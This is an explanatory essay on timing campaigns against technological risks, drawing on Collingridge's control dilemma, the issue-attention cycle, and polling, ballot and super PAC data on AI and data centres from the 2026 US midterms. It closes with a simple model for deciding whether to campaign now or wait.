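# When to campaign on the risks of a new technology: public concern, industry power and timing

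## Why early campaigns lack evidence and late ones lack power

People campaigning for limits on cigarettes, fossil fuels, social media and artificial intelligence (AI) have all had to decide when to start. Their demands range from warning labels and disclosure rules to bans. They usually face an industry that profits from the product and a public concerned with other things. The evidence of harm tends to grow over the years, but so does the industry. Campaigners therefore want to know whether there is a good time to act at all, which is hardest to judge when the harm still looks abstract and the industry is already strong.

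Two aspects of public opinion matter to that choice. *Public concern* is the share of people who say a risk worries them or who favour rules on it. *Salience* is how much the issue weighs with people when they vote, act or follow politics, and it can be low while concern is high. By the 1990s, according to *Public Opinion on the Environment*, in the magazine *Resources*, practically all Americans cared about the environment. Yet when the polling firm Roper Starch asked in January 1996 which problems troubled people most, 12 percent included air and water pollution and 47 percent included crime.

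### The control dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the timing problem its standard form, the *control dilemma*, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it. Early on they can change it but know too little to justify doing so. By the time they know, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". The philosopher Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example, the motor car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, decades later, change was hard.

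The knowledge half of the dilemma is that evidence comes late. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that a technology's effects show only once firms have put it into products and sold them widely, and people have adjusted their lives around them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, describes the same worry as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

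Late campaigns lack power because of *entrenchment*, the growth of money, jobs, habits, infrastructure and political allies that makes a technology hard to restrict. A city that has spread its housing along motorways cannot easily cut driving. Collingridge mainly emphasised interdependence: once other technologies rely on one technology, changing it means changing them too. *Product dependence* is the part of entrenchment that comes from users and buyers, who would themselves lose something if the product were scarcer or worse.

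*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the argument, about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time is questionable. In Collingridge's sequence, an industry is weak while the harm is uncertain and strong by the time the harm is clear. But a company that is already rich from older products can launch a new one with its lobbyists, capital and customers in place. Its critics then face a powerful opponent while they still have little evidence, without the easy early period that Collingridge took for granted.

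### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

Even a young industry has an advantage over the people it may harm. Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete, immediate and easy for particular people to capture, while the harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse, delayed and collective.

Suppose a rule would cost each of five firms $100 million a year and spare each of 100 million people $10 of harm. The rule is worth having, since it prevents $1 billion of harm for $500 million. But each firm can sensibly spend millions on lawyers, lobbyists and studies to stop it, and five firms can agree on how to split the spending. Hardly anyone will give up an afternoon for $10, especially since they get the $10 whether or not they help to win the rule. The problem is worse when the harm is delayed, because people whom a product will harm in twenty years may not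 know they have a stake.

Uncertainty tends to favour the same side. Parson cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when nobody knows a fishery's sustainable catch, political pressure leads to optimistic assumptions and larger catches, even where laws exist to prevent overfishing.

This advantage shrinks when salience is high, because officials then have to worry about voters as well as firms. It is also inaccurate to describe the conflict as a few winners against many losers when most people enjoy the product. Where product dependence is strong, many of the people the campaign hopes to protect side with the firms.

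### Choosing technologies that people can correct

According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's answers to it. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting because he thought that people cannot list a technology's possible outcomes in its early days, let alone put probabilities on them. He worked instead on making later change cheaper. In his view, a good decision under ignorance is "corrigible", meaning that if it turns out to be wrong, people find the mistake quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and correcting it costs little. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

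In practice, Collingridge preferred small units and low fixed costs. An electricity supply with many small plants is easier to change than one that depends on a few huge ones. He worried about long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure, and he studied these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

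He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build the power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast comes true, and the next round of building looks prudent. To counter this, he wanted lasting public scrutiny of technical decisions and less deference to experts paid by the industry or the government.

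Collingridge admitted that flexibility costs money, since small plants give up economies of scale and monitoring has to be paid for. Croy objects that these costs can't be estimated in advance. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have estimated the cost of watching for it either, so advice to pay for flexibility is useless without some ability to predict which mistakes will matter. Croy's own answer is that knowledge comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. When knowledge is very thin, he recommends developing several options and making sure that some of them are easy to reverse. That seems right, and it preserves a more modest version of Collingridge's advice.

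This problem may help campaigners decide what to demand. A duty to disclose test results or report accidents needs much less evidence of harm than a ban does, is easier to repeal, and produces the evidence that later decisions will need. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that delaying transparency rules until there is more evidence is counterproductive. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also recommend policies that generate evidence and warn that early choices about design and governance can set a lasting path.

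None of this explains how campaigners could get such a demand adopted. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as an affected party, or how those parties could gain influence against stronger interests. His remedies make control easier for whoever holds power, but a firm still paying off a large plant has little reason to want them.

### Which risks governments have controlled

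Parson accepts the tension between knowledge and control but denies that it makes control impossible. Collingridge drew mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s, above all nuclear power and pollution. Parson argues that industrial democracies have since had remarkable success with many of those risks. He identifies three types of risk that governments have managed fairly well and three that they have managed badly or with great difficulty, though he treats these groupings as loose.

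| Record | Type of risk | What helped or hindered control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | New technology, familiar way of doing harm | Regulators already understand the flows of energy or pollutants | Air pollution from burning fuel |
| Better | Complex systems with precaution built in | Few operators, standard designs and layers of back-up make up for weak knowledge | Civil aviation |
| Better | Extreme dangers from scientific research | Public funders and a small expert community can pause or review the work | Fears that heavy-ion collisions at Brookhaven could destroy the Earth |
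| Worse | Newly discovered way of doing harm | Honest scientific doubt mixes with the self-interest of an established industry | Synthetic chemicals accumulating in wildlife, which Rachel Carson publicised in 1962 |
| Worse | Harm that depends on how people and societies respond | Effects emerge late, and control means policing behaviour | Smartphones and driving safety |
| Worse | Loosely defined technologies under a single name | Rules hit the wrong target, or small technical advances evade them | Cloning |

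Parson himself says the successes are open to argument. The collider experiments went ahead and nothing terrible happened, which could reflect good risk assessment or luck. He counts nuclear power as a success for its operating record, but lists waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons as unresolved. The failures are more relevant to digital products. Parson puts the effects of social media on adolescents among the harms that depend on people's responses, and AI among the loosely defined technologies. In both groups, knowledge and control are weak at the same time, so a campaigner cannot count on one to make up for the other.

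Parson's most encouraging remark for campaigners applies only to familiar ways of doing harm. Advocates of control "often lose these fights in the first round or two", he writes, but their prospects improve over time. As the polluting activity grows, it becomes harder to argue that it is too small to matter, and as engineers demonstrate cleaner methods, it becomes harder to argue that control is impossible or ruinous. Parson cites estimates from the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, that deaths from coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 a year in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. The figures also show how many people were dying each year before that happened. Parson adds that letting control lag behind and then catch up works only if the delay causes no sudden collapse or irreversible damage, so a campaigner who expects irreversible harm cannot treat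 early defeats as a normal stage on the way to winning.

### Why public attention fades

A long campaign also depends on people staying interested. The American economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that they rarely do, and described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle".

In the pre-problem stage the harm exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second stage the public discovers the problem, becomes alarmed, and feels euphoric confidence that society can fix it quickly. The trigger is often a *focusing event*, a sudden accident, scandal or disclosure that draws public and official attention to the problem, such as the partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979. In the third stage people gradually realise how much they would have to give up to solve the problem. In the fourth, intense interest declines.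 In the last, the post-problem stage, the issue persists with less attention and occasional revivals of interest.

The turn comes in the third stage, partly because of money and partly because people discover that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people including themselves. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog and congestion but also takes people where they want to go. Some people then get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Usually another issue is entering its own stage of discovery and attracts attention because it is new. A slow harm from a popular product meets all three conditions that Downs thought made the cycle most likely: most people do not suffer directly from the problem, its causes bring significant benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, and it has little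 intrinsic drama.

Downs based the issue-attention cycle on his own observation. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Most policy areas had a peak decade. Energy had 3 such changes in the 1960s and 40 between 1970 and mid-1982, an increase they link to the energy crisis. A period like that can bring a *policy window*, a limited time in which a stalled proposal can become law.

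However, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before it in the five policy areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the two periods. Downs had expected something similar, since agencies and programmes that governments create during the excitement usually outlast it.

Peters and Hogwood also noted that Downs did not make clear whether the public grasps the cost of a remedy before or after a law passes. If people grasp it afterwards, an agency with staff, a budget and clients already exists to defend the policy. But if they grasp it beforehand, the campaign may leave only a memory of public concern. Opponents therefore have good reason to talk about costs early, and campaigners to have a workable bill ready before interest peaks.

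Public attention alone may achieve less than either side supposes. *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities*, published by Good Authority, describes a study that drew on 268 scholarly histories of US domestic policy since 1945. Significant new laws, executive orders, agency rules or court decisions on an issue were no more likely after the public named it the country's most important problem. This does not flatly contradict Peters and Hogwood, because they counted changes of any size to government organisations, while the later study counted only policy changes that historians thought significant. An average over many issues can also hide cases in which public pressure was decisive. But the study found that public concern and media coverage usually don't change how coalitions form inside government, so a campaign that has drawn attention to an issue but has no allies there should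 not expect a law to follow.

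## Measuring public concern and industry power

Before setting a date, a campaigner needs to know how much the public cares and how entrenched the industry is. Campaigners who rely on a single number can easily misjudge both, as the politics of AI in the United States in late 2026 illustrates. In a poll published in October, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast. After the midterm elections on 3 November, a Republican pollster reported that AI had driven 1 percent of votes. Yet in local ballot contests held the same day, opponents of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, won 40 of 41.

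### Four measures of concern

The 64 percent figure measures stated worry. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. About a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 percent thought it too slow. Among Democrats, 76 percent were worried, as were 54 percent of Republicans. A question like this can track opinion over several years if the wording stays the same, but it captures intensity poorly because someone who has worried about AI for a decade counts the same as someone who first thought about it during the interview.

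Pollsters can also measure support for rules. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the same poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But hardly anyone would argue for the opposite, so a question about a particular rule is more informative. In a Bowling Green State University poll, for example, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

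Even questions about particular rules usually don't mention what people would have to give up for them. About half of the AP-NORC respondents also gave high importance to promoting technological innovation, but they did not have to choose between innovation and control. Downs expected enthusiasm to fade once people realised what they would have to give up for a remedy. A campaigner can check for this in advance by asking half of a sample about the rule alone and the other half about the rule and what they would likely have to give up for it.

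The closest measure of salience is where people rank an issue among those that affect their vote, and the results vary greatly with the wording of the question. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects the first three results below. The fourth comes from Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who spoke at a discussion covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

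| Poll | What the pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to the vote for Congress | 56% "crucial" or "major" factor |
| AP Voter Poll | How much AI data centres mattered | About 25% "crucial" |
| TrueDot, paid for by OpenAI | The most important issue in the vote | 3% chose data centres, 14th of 15 issues |
| Cygnal | What drove the vote | 1% chose AI, last on the list |

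The top two polls let voters rate each issue separately, so a voter could call everything crucial. In NBC's poll, 90 percent gave one of the top two ratings to government corruption and 89 percent to the cost of living, which makes 56 percent less impressive. The bottom two polls made people pick, so an issue that every voter ranked third would score zero.

TrueDot also ran an experiment on wording, which Lundry describes. It randomly split its sample of 1,952 registered voters into two halves. Interviewers asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to those who said yes. In that half, 33 percent reported an influence. OpenAI had an interest in low numbers, but a random split within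 one survey is hard to slant. The 24-point gap is a good reason to distrust any claim about salience that doesn't give the exact question.

The last measure is action, such as signing petitions, attending meetings, giving money or voting on the issue. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November about 80 percent of voters still voted to overturn each rezoning. Gathering signatures takes evenings and weekends, so it is much better evidence of how strongly people feel than an answer to a pollster. Politicians' behaviour is also worth recording, because their careers depend on how well they read the public. Campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television advertisements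 that featured data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

### Why the three results do not conflict

A vote for Congress covers dozens of issues, and in 2026 others mattered more to voters. About 4 in 10 named the economy as the country's most important issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). A local ballot measure lets people vote on one issue separately, so somebody who chose a candidate because of grocery prices could also vote against a data centre on the same ballot paper, without trading one concern for the other.

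Lundry reports that 62 percent of Republicans and 87 percent of Democrats in the CBS News exit poll opposed a data centre in their community. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) explains that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Their opposition to data centres did not change their vote for Congress.

The three figures also describe different groups of people. AP-NORC interviewed a sample of all adults, while Cygnal's figure covers voters. The ballot contests took place only where citizens or officials had put a question to the voters, often because a project might soon be built there, so those towns are not a representative sample of the country.

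The count depends on definitions. Mills lists 27 measures in which voters approved restrictions or expressed opposition, 13 in which they rejected proposals that would have helped developers, and one exception in Harwood, North Dakota. Lundry counts 47 measures, of which the restricting side won 46. The tracker Lundry built, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes rules requiring voter approval if their purpose was to stop a data centre, and this broader definition may explain the difference. An early report made opposition look much weaker. Curi's *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (2026), written the morning after the election, reported that of 41 data centre measures on the ballot, about two dozen designed to restrict or block development appeared to have passed. That figure leaves out the places where a "no" vote blocked the developer.

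People can vote against a data centre for reasons other than AI. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills and 15 percent chose harms from AI. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability and that a data centre was the one pressure on household budgets that people could vote down. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, thinks broader anxiety about AI also affected how people saw the buildings. Both can be right, but an organisation that wants safety tests for AI models can't claim all 40 victories as support for its own proposal.

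Opposition was also stronger when data centres were closer to home. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40 percent opposed data centres nationally, 52 percent in their state and 65 percent in their own town. In ballot results, the restricting side did better when the measure was directly about data centres. It averaged 81 percent in advisory votes on whether voters wanted data centres and 78 percent on outright bans, but only 51 percent on five procedural rules that never mentioned data centres, such as a public vote on big developments.

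This weakens the case for starting with modest demands such as disclosure and review rules, which may attract less enthusiasm than bans. Five measures in five places are thin evidence, and the average would be 57 percent without Harwood, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a review requirement. Still, campaigners who propose a procedure should probably name what it is meant to control.

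### Which measure predicts law

Voters can make law directly only through binding ballot measures, which take effect without a legislature's consent. Ten of the votes in Lundry's count were advisory. Elsewhere, voters have to persuade officials, and the study that Good Authority described found that significant federal action on an issue was no more likely when people named it the country's top problem. If even a top ranking predicts action poorly, a large share of worried people is unlikely to predict it better.

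Officials care most about whether ignoring an issue will hurt them politically. If 1 percent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by two percentage points, which can decide a close race but not a safe one. A small group that will change its vote, donate or fill a council chamber can therefore have more influence than a large majority that shares its view but does nothing.

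Visible action can also change who holds office. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The Texas winner, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned for a halt to construction until the state passed new rules. Incumbents may also change their positions before an election. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the discussion Mills covered that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Only the Pennsylvania governor kept his job. Mamo thought public resistance explained the governors' shift but said he had not seen their private polling.

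Of the four measures, action best predicts new laws, but only laws about the thing people acted on. The November votes suggest that limits on where companies can build are likely, but they are much weaker evidence about rules for testing or releasing AI models. However, Curi reports that Democrats in several districts ran advertisements attacking Republicans for a 2025 vote to weaken state AI laws, and that some of those Republicans lost. This suggests politicians think AI policy more generally can win them votes, though many Republicans lost that night for other reasons.

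Public worry and support for rules can still help campaigners decide how to frame a proposal and which politicians to approach. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Since neither party had a clear advantage on the issue, campaigners had reason to look for sponsors in both. Cygnal's results also support this approach, as the voters who ranked AI last among their reasons for voting still placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

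### Signs of industry power

Spending is the easiest sign of industry power to find. In the United States, organisations that lobby Congress publicly report their spending, and super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission. A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Some nonprofit groups that campaign on issues can keep their donors secret, so the public totals are best read as minimums.

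Committed capital may matter more, because owners will fight hard to protect investments they cannot recover. Curi puts the planned AI buildout at $10 trillion. Most of the US data centres due in 2027 were already under construction by the election, she reports, so voters had largely missed their chance to affect them. She writes that a moratorium in Texas lasting more than six months would therefore mainly delay capacity due in 2028. Texas accounts for 41 percent of that capacity, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

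Investment wins local support when it creates jobs, and the data centre industry looked weak on this measure. People in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". A car factory employs thousands of people who vote nearby, while an expensive data centre can have few permanent workers to defend it. Construction jobs and property taxes also bring some support, but a campaigner should find out how many jobs will remain after the building opens.

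The number of daily users is a rough measure of product dependence, but it does not measure how much those people would mind a restriction. Researchers who study social media have therefore asked users what it would take to make them give up an app. People who depend on a product also do not always support its expansion. When Buchanan's firm explained that data centres help to run GPS navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that those services already worked well enough and saw no need for more data centres.

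A government can come to depend on an industry for tax revenue, military equipment or economic growth, or can commit itself to the industry's success. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that the Texas sales-tax exemption for data centres is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump resisted slowing AI because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Such commitments give an industry political support even when it is unpopular, but they can also backfire. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso quoted by Ruddock, saw rural voters connect the tax break with school closures.

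An industry's power also depends on whether its firms agree. If they do, they can use the same money to threaten every politician and give every committee the same testimony. When they split, their critics gain expert witnesses, donors and proof that some firms can live with a rule. By October 2026 even some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, suspected that the companies disagreed less than they appeared to and that some of those inviting regulation wanted very little of it. A campaigner can test a sympathetic firm's support by asking it to endorse the text of a particular bill.

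### How an early lead becomes hard to reverse

Several of these signs tend to grow together because of *increasing returns*, meaning each person or firm that adopts a product makes it more attractive to the next. The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the consequences in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more valuable as more people use them. At first, everyone buys their favourite. Then, by chance, one technology, say A, pulls ahead, and eventually its lead matters more to the buyers who prefer B than their original preference does. From then on everyone buys A, and the market has reached *lock-in*.

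Suppose a B-lover values B at $100 more than A when both have the same number of users, and each extra user adds 10 cents of value. The threshold for switching to A is a lead of 1,000 users, since $100 divided by $0.10 is 1,000. If a government wants to bring that buyer back to B, the subsidy it needs depends on how long it waits. When A leads by 1,500 users, its lead adds $150 of value, but the buyer's taste for B offsets $100 of that, so a subsidy slightly above $50 is enough. When A leads by 5,000, the government needs more than $400 for each new buyer.

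In Arthur's model, nobody can predict from buyers' preferences alone which technology will win, and the winner may serve people worse in the long run than a rival would have. He identified four sources of increasing returns: large set-up costs, learning by doing, the benefits of using what others use, and expectations that a product will win. AI plausibly has all four. A company that has paid for a data centre wants to use its full capacity, and a firm that has arranged its work around one AI system finds it expensive to switch.

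In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson applied the argument to government and claimed that the effects are often stronger in politics than in markets. Groups that win early can use public authority to change the rules in their own favour. Voters find it hard to trace a bad result to its cause, and politicians who soon face re-election have little reason to accept losses now for benefits that come later. Constitutions and legislative procedures also deliberately make existing laws hard to repeal. A tax break, for example, gives the firms that receive it both money and a reason to organise in its defence. Pierson therefore argued that the order of events matters a great deal, and that a small event early on can have more influence than a large one later.

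Neither argument shows that every popular technology is locked in. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, because they found little good evidence that the rival layout was better. The Texas result also shows that growth can create opponents as well as allies. A claim of lock-in is most convincing when a campaigner can name what would be lost by switching and who would lose it.

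### What lobbying money buys

A spending total would be enough to measure power if money reliably bought policy. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists tested whether it does in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Studying only famous battles would have skewed their sample towards issues with plenty of money and conflict, so they picked lobbyists at random from federal disclosure records and asked what they had been working on. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, many of which most Americans had never heard of. They interviewed more than 300 people involved, identified the sides on each issue, compared the sides' resources and followed what happened to the policy.

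About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change anything. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, and having allies in high government positions was a better predictor. When policy changed, it tended to change substantially, which fits a system where pressure builds against strong resistance.

Money had a weak effect partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, which made the sides more evenly matched than their individual members. Existing policy also reflected earlier victories, and wealthy interests had less need to win new ones when the rules already suited them. Defending those rules was also easier than changing them, because supporters of a bill have to get it through committee, both chambers and the president, while opponents can stop it at any of these stages.

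The 5 percent figure covers only issues on which somebody had already hired a lobbyist, so it leaves out people who could not afford to get a problem onto the agenda. The research also predates super PACs, which appeared in 2010. It shows only that the richer side in a Washington dispute cannot count on winning, not that money is useless.

A campaigner first has to establish which side needs a new law. People who want federal safety rules for AI have to change the status quo, which gives the companies an advantage because they only have to block a bill. But some of the companies also want *preemption*, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. They need Congress to act to override state AI laws, so on that issue their opponents only have to block a bill. The outcome of the fights over AI bills after the midterms depends partly on which side is trying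 to pass a law.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The midterms offer a test of the power scale, because AI companies and their executives put large sums into an election while voters were paying attention. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks of super PACs, both with donors from the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and some of the company's investors funded Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 and wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook. The other network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Its donors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money did not go to elections.

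The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. They spent $21.3 million of this for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of advanced AI models. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spending about $15 million for him.

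Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's money may have helped to keep Bores out of Congress, but it did not give the seat to someone who had run against regulation. Bores also had the larger sum behind him, so his defeat is hardly evidence that the richer side wins.

The networks then pulled back. Using election records up to late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and the prospect of losing jobs to AI. This is plausible, because help from an unpopular industry may hurt a candidate if voters associate the two.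 The networks may also have spent on safe seats to win goodwill from people who were almost certain to be in Congress.

In competitive general-election races, AI super PACs spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Over the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats.

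It is hard to tell how much of this was about AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and in such a year many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. Republicans whom Public First supported also did badly, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than the networks' positions on regulation.

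The industry did not agree on what the results meant. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First, which was itself partly backed by the industry, called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, writes that the losing super PACs deny having lost, and explains how they can make a poor record look good. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that the AI groups modelled themselves on, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI super PACs also won all their races that were never in doubt, but most of their money in competitive races supported losing candidates.

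A win rate is a poor measure of power unless it excludes safe seats, and even then it captures only part of what an industry can do. Crypto groups did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of their $48.5 million backed winners, perhaps because fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. In California, opponents of a proposed tax on billionaires, including technology leaders and the Democratic governor Gavin Newsom, appeared to be heading for victory in the early count. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that allies in office matter more than money alone.

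The AI industry had plenty of money in late 2026, but it was divided and few voters were willing to defend its buildings, so spending totals alone would have overstated its strength with voters. It is probably stronger in Congress than the election results suggest, because it can still win there by stopping a bill.

### Recognising the stage of an issue

Measures of public concern and industry power do not always move together, so a campaigner should judge the stage of each demand separately. In late 2026, limits on American data centres had reached the middle stage, as majorities favoured them and people were already taking action. Rules for AI models had widespread support but much less independent action behind them, and the companies they would regulate had the capital of a late-stage industry. The table gives typical combinations as rough guides, without fixed thresholds.

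| Stage | Signs in public concern | Signs in industry power | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | People express worry when pollsters ask, but few rank the issue highly or act on it | Little capital committed, few daily users, few lobbyists | Taking stated worry for a mandate, or missing the rich parent companies behind a small new product |
| Middle | Majorities back particular rules; petitions, local votes and campaign advertisements appear | Construction speeds up, firms set up political groups and may disagree about regulation | Taking a low rank among voting issues for indifference, or a local victory for support for every rule |
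| Late | Many people know the harm at first hand, and officials fear losing their seats over it | Jobs, public revenue and daily life depend on the product, and firms defend it together | Assuming that public anger will outweigh dependence, or that one lost election has broken the industry |

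## Working out whether to campaign now or wait

The strength of the evidence, the power of the industry and the amount of harm still preventable change at different speeds. A campaigner can compare starting dates by putting a rough number on each of these. The model below illustrates this with invented inputs. It can help identify which assumption a decision depends on, but it can't predict whether a real campaign will win.

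### A single attempt

The value of a campaign at time t is k(t) × (1 − e(t)) × h(t). Here k is the persuasiveness of the evidence, from 0 (it convinces nobody) to 1 (it convinces everyone whose agreement the campaign needs), and e is entrenchment, from 0 (the industry cannot resist) to 1 (the industry can block anything). The chance of winning is k × (1 − e), and h is the share of the total harm that a rule could still prevent. A value of 0.18 means that the campaign would prevent 18 percent of the harm on average.

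| Year | Evidence (k) | Entrenchment (e) | Preventable harm (h) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.252 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.168 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.048 |

The best time for a single attempt is year 3. By then the evidence is twice as persuasive as at the start, and the industry is still fairly weak. At year 9 the evidence is even better, but the chance of winning is only 12 percent and most of the harm can no longer be prevented.

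In these inputs, the industry starts out weak. If instead a rich company launches the product and entrenchment is 0.6 throughout, the four values become 0.08, 0.144, 0.168 and 0.128, and the best date moves to year 6. Every value before year 6 is lower than in the table, but a campaign loses less by waiting because there is no early period of weakness to miss. A campaign therefore has reason to hurry if its opponent is becoming more powerful or the harm is becoming harder to prevent, but not merely because the opponent is already powerful.

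### Trying early and then trying again

Campaigners can usually try more than once. An attempt at year 0, followed by another at year 3 if the first fails, is worth 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.252 × d, where 0.82 is the chance that the first attempt fails and d is the share of the later chance that remains after a failure. If d is 1, failure does no damage and the two attempts together are worth 0.387. If d is 0, a failed first attempt rules out later success, so the total is only 0.18. Trying early beats waiting for year 3, which is worth 0.252, whenever d is above about 0.35.

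If an early campaign fails, the campaigners may lose credibility, especially if they predicted harm by a date that has passed. The industry may hire lobbyists and form a trade association years sooner than it otherwise would have. Journalists and the public may also feel they have already heard the story.

d depends on how many of these happen together. If the failure only provokes the industry, so that entrenchment at year 3 is 0.5 instead of 0.3, then d is 0.71 and the early attempt was still worth making. If it also makes the evidence half as persuasive, d falls to 0.36 and the advantage almost disappears. d can also exceed 1, because a lost campaign may leave behind trained staff, a drafted bill and a few sympathetic legislators. Parson observed that advocates of control often lose the first round or two and then do better, which suggests a high d for familiar kinds of pollution. But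 he gave no figures, and a campaigner against a new kind of harm has less reason to expect the same.

The 0.35 threshold is too favourable to starting early, because it is based on two attempts for the early starter and only one for the person who waits. If both can keep trying until year 6, and each failure does the same proportional damage, d has to be above about 0.5 for starting early to be better. If both have money for only two attempts, trying in years 3 and 6 is better than trying in years 0 and 3 unless d is above 0.84. An organisation with steady funding can therefore justify starting earlier than one that is spending a single grant.

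### What if the harm is not real?

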